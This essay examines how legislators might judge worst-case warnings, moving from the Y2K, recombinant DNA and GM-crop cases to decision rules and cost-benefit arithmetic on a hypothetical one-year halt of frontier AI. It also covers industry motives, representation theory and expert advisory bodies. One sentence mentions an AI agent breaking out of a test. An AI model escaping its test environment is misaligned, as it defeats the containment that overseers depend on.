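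The economist John Quiggin predicted in 1999 that the Y2K bug would cause little trouble. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent on the problem was wasted. His best evidence is that almost all of those who did much less came through without serious trouble. Italy's official committee first met in February 1999, and much of eastern Europe ignored the problem, as did many small firms and schools in rich countries. He also points out that many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their computers were already handling the new dates. One consultancy had expected 35% of all failures to occur in 1999, but no critical system was reported to have failed. Quiggin thinks governments should have repaired essential systems in advance and let everyone else fix faults as they appeared.

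The Senate committee admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising". It suggested that the latecomers had used tools and knowledge that others had already paid for, that multinational companies had repaired systems in the countries where they operated, and that many organisations had extra staff ready or switched to manual work. Thomas agrees about the tools, noting that the cost of repairs had fallen from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies. Quiggin answers that if waiting worked so well for Italy, Australia should have waited too, and that Italy's old computers should have made it more vulnerable.

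Italy was better prepared than Quiggin implies, though. Thomas cites estimates that in 1999 the United States spent about $195 for every telephone line in the country (a rough way to allow for how much technology each country used), Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. Italy got much the same result for half as much per line, so Americans apparently could have spent much less. The true gap in spending was probably wider, because Americans had been paying for repairs for years before 1999.

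Reports of failures are also incomplete. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents to the international monitoring centre, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. Many small failures, such as jammed ticket machines, may have gone unreported, but hardly any large ones could have, because a government could not keep quiet about a national blackout.

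The two sides partly agree. Quiggin accepts that essential systems needed repair, and Thomas accepts that consultants, suppliers and headline writers exaggerated. The extreme forecasts about embedded chips were the least accurate. The Senate committee reports that in late 1998 and early 1999 analysts expected 2–3% of these chips to fail. Tests at the end of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. By then organisations had spent most of the money. The committee still judged the effort justified by what it had known earlier. That is a fair way to judge a decision, but the committee was evaluating its own work.

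Quiggin attributes the overspending to fear of blame. A manager who recommended waiting would have saved other people money but faced lawsuits if anything had failed. Recommending that everything be checked was safer, because managers could credit the checks if nothing happened. Few policymakers believed the people who predicted collapse, but those predictions made a huge repair programme look moderate and made sceptics look like the opposite extreme.

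### Why a heeded warning can look like a false one

Many worst-case predictions describe what will happen if people don't act. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's response to the Y2K computer bug, said shortly after 1 January 2000 that the world as we knew it would have ended if people had done nothing more after early 1998. When people act on such a prediction and the disaster doesn't happen, either the action worked or there was never much danger.

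Suppose someone thinks the Y2K computer fault was equally likely to be a grave danger or a trivial one. If it was trivial, 1 January 2000 was certain to be quiet. If it was grave, a country that repaired nearly everything still had, say, a 95% chance of a quiet day, so a quiet day there lowers the probability that the danger was grave only from 50% to 49%. A country that did nothing might have had only a 10% chance of escaping a grave fault, so the same calm would lower the probability to 9%. If a country's repairs gave it an even chance, the probability would fall to 33%. People who agree on everything that happened in Italy can therefore draw different conclusions if they disagree about how well prepared it was.

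One way to check a warning is to look at what happened where people took fewer precautions. The NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA from 1979, and thousands of laboratories then worked under the looser rules without causing the feared epidemic. Americans planted and ate genetically modified crops on a large scale while Europe held back. Such comparisons would reveal a sudden disaster more easily than slow or subtle harm. They cannot test predictions of human extinction, because if those came true nobody would be left to make the comparison. The evidence would have to come from tests and smaller incidents.

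An official evaluation could also help, but few people had a reason to ask for one. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on the year 2000 problem and published a 17-page report that did not analyze costs and benefits. Quiggin observes in *Y2K* that, twenty-five years later, hardly anyone has changed their mind. Politicians have another reason to neglect the question. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparation. Elected officials may therefore gain little from prevention, unlike the managers Quiggin describes, who were safest if they overspent on it.

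### The three cases compared

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–78 | Modified crops in Europe, 1998–2004 | Year 2000 problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who warned | Biologists who worked in the field | Campaigners, some scientists and some governments | Computer specialists, auditors, consultants and officials |
| How far experts agreed | Divided at first, mostly reassured by 1978 | Scientific bodies mostly saw no special danger; a minority dissented | Agreed that the fault was real, but not how serious it was |
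| Whether harm could be observed early | Partly, by testing bacteria and monitoring workers | Partly, in field trials and in countries that grew the crops | Largely, by setting clocks forward |
| What elected bodies did | Cambridge allowed the work under extra rules; Congress passed no law | Ministers halted approvals, banned some products and agreed labelling rules | Congress held hearings, paid for repairs and passed two laws |
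| Later judgement | The feared epidemic never came, and most biologists think the early fears were too great | EU reviews found no more risk than in conventional breeding | Repairs prevented real failures, but the share of wasted money is still in dispute |

Three cases chosen for their differences cannot show how often warnings are right or what usually leads a legislature to act, because too much varies between them. Congress may have acted on the year 2000 problem because experts and officials broadly agreed, because the date was fixed, or because nobody powerful objected, and one case is not enough to tell which of these mattered. The two biological cases involve much the same technology and some of the same fears, so they are not independent.

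None of the three cases ended in disaster, so they make warnings look less reliable than they are. Other cases would give the opposite impression. British officials knew by 1930 that asbestos dust was destroying workers' lungs, but Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. Officials also played down the danger of BSE, mentioned above only as a reason for European distrust, and the human disease killed more than 170 people in Britain. No choice of cases can remove this bias for predictions of human extinction, because people can only look back on technologies that humanity survived.

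## How representatives should weigh worst cases and expert advice

A legislator who hears that AI could kill everyone cannot know whether the warning will prove right, like the one about asbestos, or wrong, like the one about embedded chips. Philosophers and economists have proposed rules for deciding without knowing. These rules can lead to opposite votes on the same bill, and some don't use the probabilities that experts argue about.

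### Rules for deciding under a threat

To use expected value, a legislator multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. A legislator using maximin ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows how overcautious this can be. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, a legislator using maximin must pick the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even though the second could yield 15.

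Under precautionary principles, governments should act against a serious threat before scientists have proved that it exists. In the strongest versions, developers must show that their product is safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that such a principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction both create risks and the principle forbids both. He defends a narrower rule for catastrophes in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), partly because politicians tend to put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future.

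The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable when four conditions hold:

- nobody can estimate the likelihoods, or only very insecurely
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees them
- the options that maximin rejects could end in something unacceptable
- the threats are realistic.

Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for his rule. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, says this example now looks badly out of date, which suggests that people can easily persuade themselves that the conditions hold. The fourth condition is especially open to dispute. The philosopher Hopster says a doom scenario must be at least minimally plausible to justify precautions. Marcus complains that nobody has explained how AI would kill every human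 being, which is in effect a claim that extinction is not even minimally plausible.

Sunstein objects that real decisions rarely meet the second condition. If a society can remove a threat of catastrophe for almost nothing, it should obviously do so and hardly needs a rule. In real disputes, precautions are expensive, and eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice large gains in health, safety and wealth. He rejects the common objection that only someone infinitely afraid of risk would use maximin, because that objection assumes people know the odds. He is more persuaded by the objection that people are rarely completely ignorant of the odds. Regulators can often say at least that a risk lies between, for example, 1% and 5%.

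### A year's delay, worked through

Suppose a legislature is deciding whether to halt frontier AI development for a year. Three groups of experts put the chance that AI will kill everyone in the country at 0.1%, 5% and 50%. According to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, and the fall in economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic cost Americans nearly 4% of GDP. If the halt also cost 4% of GDP, that would be about $3,400 per person.

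The legislature also needs to know how much the delay would reduce the risk. If safety researchers used the year to remove a tenth of the risk, the delay would be worth 5% × 1/10 × $10 million, or $50,000 per person, by the 5% group's estimate. The table shows the delay's value for each group if researchers remove a tenth of the risk and if they remove only a thousandth.

| Chance of catastrophe | Delay removes a tenth of the risk | Delay removes a thousandth of the risk |
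|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,000: do not delay | $10: do not delay |
| 5% | $50,000: delay | $500: do not delay |
| 50% | $500,000: delay | $5,000: delay |

Nobody could pay $500,000 for a year's delay, and agencies derive the $10 million figure from much smaller risks, so the largest amounts are useful only for deciding whether to delay. In the first column, the delay is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.34%. A legislator who is nearly sure that the 0.1% group is right, but gives the 50% group one chance in 200 of being right, should use a combined risk of about 0.35% and vote for the delay. In the second column, the threshold is 34%. The decision therefore depends as much on how far a delay would reduce the risk as on how large the risk is, but the big surveys of researchers mainly covered the size of the risk.

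Maximin favors carrying on without the one-year delay, whichever experts are right, because everyone might die either way and the delay would also leave each person $3,400 poorer. The encyclopedia describes a similar case by Sven Ove Hansson, in which people can treat a dying lake with a chemical that has side effects and may not work. Under maximin, they should leave the lake alone. Maximin would support only a measure that ruled out the catastrophe, such as a worldwide ban that everybody obeyed. Gardiner's conditions do not support the delay either, because it does not guarantee an acceptable minimum.

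Under another rule, minimax regret, legislators choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. A needless delay would mean a regret of $3,400 per person, while refusing a delay that would have saved everyone would mean a regret of nearly $10 million per person. Legislators following this rule would therefore choose the delay at all three probabilities. With either maximin or minimax regret, legislators don't have to agree on how likely each outcome is, but they do have to agree on which outcomes are possible, and a very small chance counts as much as a large one.

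Jones's own model deals with spending on safety instead of delay. If the risk is 1% and spending could remove half of it, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. The best amount falls to 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 0.5%, and to nothing if it is 0.1%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a different model and finds that even at a 1% risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year. Jones counts only people already alive. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley say that democratic governments should not base catastrophe policy on the interests of all future generations, because that argument would justify extreme sacrifices today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already calls for much more spending.

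All these calculations leave out people who might die waiting for the benefits of AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure ageing. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom favours waiting when safety research is making progress, but for less than ten years in most of his cases.

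Bostrom's argument can change the answer in the example. If AI would end nearly all those deaths, a year's delay would mean losing about 62 million lives, or 0.75% of the world's population. A delay that removed a tenth of the risk would save more lives than it lost only if the risk was above roughly 7.5%, so the 5% group would now oppose it. The calculation overstates AI's benefit, since no technology would end disease and ageing on the day of its launch. Bostrom's simplest model also assumes that people would trade 40 fairly safe years for a small chance of living 1,400, and he leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the acceleration that Bostrom defends "abhorrent".

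### Whether inaction also assumes a number

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the calculation at its first step, because they consider the experts' percentages guesses. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they also argue that legitimacy requires a government to explain any restriction on people's freedom without relying on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A legislator who cites a forecaster's 10% has to explain where it came from, and the forecaster usually cannot say. They also fear that once someone attaches even a 1% chance to billions of deaths, the arithmetic will justify almost any measure. The legislator swayed by one chance in 200 shows that this fear is reasonable.

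Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that everyone has an implicit forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* makes a related complaint that AI researchers' inaction seems to rest on a feeling that things go well by default. In the example, a legislator who accepts that the delay would remove a tenth of the risk but rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.34%.

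Any decision legislators make about the risk implies an estimate of its size, but it does not follow that an expert's guess is a better basis for the decision than their own. Sunstein agrees that people's choices always imply probabilities, and says the same of his two Labradors, who make decisions about cars and strangers. The dogs have no good grounds for the probabilities their choices imply.

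Breakeven analysis simplifies the decision. A legislator works out how large the risk would have to be for a measure's benefits to outweigh its costs, then asks only whether the true risk is likely to be higher. Incident-reporting rules cost so little that they are justified at almost any estimate of the risk, while a permanent ban is expensive enough to be justified only at high estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that help across a range of risk levels, including a negligible one. A reader of their essay asked whether such policies should also have to be adequate if the risk is high. Incident reporting would do little against a 50% chance of extinction, so people who find that figure credible still need to make the case for more expensive measures.

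Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants policymakers to ask experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is. The paper, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, compares AI to a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The known sides suggest a one-in-three chance of rolling a star, but the true chance could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, depending on the unseen sides.

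Experts' answers could show what they disagree about. In one study, a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could see equally little evidence that it will happen. The sceptics would then think they had good evidence that it won't, while the worried group would think that almost nobody knows anything about whether it will. A committee could examine the sceptics' evidence more easily than choose between the two percentages. Lohn concedes that the experts' answers would still be guesses.

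### Warnings from people with something to sell

Critics have two theories about why AI companies might exaggerate the dangers of AI. One is that warning that a product could end the world advertises how powerful it is. The other is that the companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Bruce Yandle added in 1983 that they do best when they have sincere allies. For example, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on principle, while bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their competitors. A scientist who is sincerely worried about AI could help a company in the same way without knowing it.

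Defenders of the warnings point to people who made sacrifices to give them. Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, so he did not invent the fear to sell a chatbot. Bengio and Russell are academics and do not sell chatbots. Academics can still gain grants, attention and book sales from a frightening subject, and those who doubt the warnings can benefit from industry funding.

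Companies' positions on bills are better evidence of their motives than their statements are. A company that wants to shut out rivals should support rules with high fixed costs for everyone and oppose rules that apply only to the largest developers. California's SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it offered little protection against start-ups. OpenAI and Google opposed it, which suggests that they were not using warnings of extinction to obtain a law like it, and that they would not accept much expense to reduce the risk. In 2023 Altman proposed to a Senate committee that an agency should license powerful models. Two years later he told another that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He may have supported licensing only while it was unlikely to become law, or he may have changed his mind about the danger or about competition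 with China.

Private records could provide more evidence of whether executives believe their own warnings. Those who do would probably plan for catastrophe in internal emails and budgets, and would sometimes delay a profitable product even when no outsider was watching. Congress can subpoena those emails and budgets. If the warnings are advertisements, executives would probably issue stronger ones before the company raises money and fewer when a strict bill has a chance of passing. Researchers could also survey employees anonymously about what they expect from AI, and ask them again after they have left and sold their shares.

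Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he believed what he wrote, but it doesn't help a legislator judge whether AI will kill anyone. A warning can also be true even if a company makes money from it.

### Constituents, conscience and experts

In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgement, and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. Political theorists call a representative who takes Burke's view a trustee, and one who does what constituents want a delegate. (Burke gave up the seat six years later, when he expected to lose it.)

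A delegate has fairly clear instructions on AI safety standards, which 86% of Americans support, but could find a poll on extinction to justify almost any position. A trustee can act without a poll but has to understand the subject, and half of the local officials surveyed in 2023 did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. Hanna Pitkin proposed a position between the two in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), arguing that representatives should act in their constituents' interests and may go against their wishes, but then owe them a good explanation. Her position suits a subject that most voters rarely think about, and it is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification. A representative can explain a law by pointing to an AI agent that broke out of a test, but would struggle to explain a law based on the median answer to a survey.

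Most trustees will rely on experts, but the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues in her dissertation *Examining the Experts* (2017) that scientists' own work involves value judgements. She therefore rejects the division of labour, associated with Max Weber, in which experts supply the facts and elected politicians supply the values. Many people think this division makes reliance on experts compatible with democracy. In *Politics and expertise* (2022), she gives the example of early Covid-19 models, which included deaths but not the economic and social effects of lockdowns, so governments got precise figures for only one side of the decision. Experts on AI make similar choices when they decide whether "catastrophe" includes a permanent loss of human power. AI companies also do much of the research on the dangers of their own models, so they influence which dangers legislators hear about.

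Pamuk (2021) would therefore give citizens a say before the science is settled. In *Risk and Fear*, she argues that a society may restrict research because the public fears it, even without sufficient evidence of harm. She also defends a democratic right to withdraw public funding from very risky research. Narayanan and Kapoor could hardly accept the first claim, since someone else's fear is a reason that a reasonable developer can reject. Pamuk answers that the people who will bear a risk must have a say in it. Her funding proposal would have little effect on frontier AI, because private investors pay for most of it. If Kuran and Sunstein are right about cascades, public fear may also reflect what a few early speakers said.

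In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, acted on the fear only temporarily, while a citizens' board looked into it.

### Fear and emergency powers

A temporary moratorium that a council votes for is different from an emergency power, which lets a president or minister act without a vote. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom made the case for extraordinary powers, arguing that if a technology ever let small groups destroy civilisation, only extremely effective policing and surveillance could stop them. But a government could also use such powers against its opponents, and a permanent loss of political freedom is itself one of the catastrophes people fear from AI.

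Emergency powers suit dangers that are sudden, visible and temporary. The danger from superintelligence has no obvious end, so an emergency declared over it would have no obvious end either. The US Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop emergencies from lasting indefinitely, but the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025, because presidents kept renewing it. In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter design, in which a legislature would have to renew emergency powers every two months, by majorities that rise in steps to 80%, so that a minority could end them.

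A power like the one in Lieu's bill, to shut down one dangerous model, is easier to limit than general emergency powers. Legislators could define what triggers a shutdown order, make it expire after a few weeks and let the company challenge it in court. Fear of extinction is a reason to be able to act fast, but not a reason to exempt the decision from later review.

### Reports, advice offices and juries

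Legislators could judge warnings better if they had advisers of their own. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the Bletchley Park summit, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. It makes no policy recommendations. It records that some experts find loss of control implausible, some find it likely, and others think it deserves attention because it would be so severe. This is more informative than a joint statement, which leaves out the views of everyone who refused to sign. But Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and also campaigns on the danger, so sceptics have a reason to distrust it. Nobody seems to have measured whether the report has changed a legislator's mind.

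Pamuk wants advisory committees to publish minority opinions instead of unanimous recommendations, according to Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024). Issues in Science and Technology's *Judging the Science* describes a precedent from 1801, when the French government asked a committee of engineers to choose between two canal tunnels and the committee instead sent back conflicting majority and minority opinions. Publishing dissents would stop a committee from hiding real uncertainty, but it could also mislead, since Koehler's experiments suggest that showing people a comment from each side makes experts look more divided than they are.

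Congress once had its own source of such advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports between 1972 and 1995 and was overseen by a board with equal numbers from both parties. In 1983 it found little scientific evidence for using lie detectors to screen employees, and five years later Congress banned most private employers from doing so. It also cast doubt on Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defence, which angered many Republicans. After Republicans won both houses in 1994, Congress stopped funding the office. Britain's Parliament has had a smaller office of this kind since 1989. Zelizer's experiment with state legislators suggests that neutral briefings can change what legislators support, so a revived office might well have some influence. It would need protection from any majority that disliked its findings on AI.

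An advice office tells legislators what experts think, but it doesn't test the experts in public. In the 1960s and 1970s, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a "science court", in which scientists on opposing sides would cross-examine each other before a panel of scientist judges. The Page 99 Test's *Zeynep Pamuk's "Politics and Expertise"* (2022) notes that President Gerald Ford supported the idea, but no government set up a permanent court. Pamuk would replace the judges with a jury of citizens, who would give non-binding advice on a policy. Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022) connects the proposal to her view that scientific knowledge is tentative. The Cambridge board, whose advice the council followed, is the closest thing to a trial of the proposal. Cross-examination might have reduced the advantage of the scientists there who favoured the research.

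Citizens' assemblies are larger, and their members usually spend several weekends hearing evidence and debating it. Ireland's assembly recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI, but their advice was not binding and extinction was not their main subject. Members of an assembly on superintelligence would have a harder task than Ireland's, because they would have to decide which experts to believe as well as what they value. A parliament could check how far to trust the result by giving two assemblies the same witnesses. If one recommended a year's delay and the other rejected it, the advice would depend largely on who was selected.
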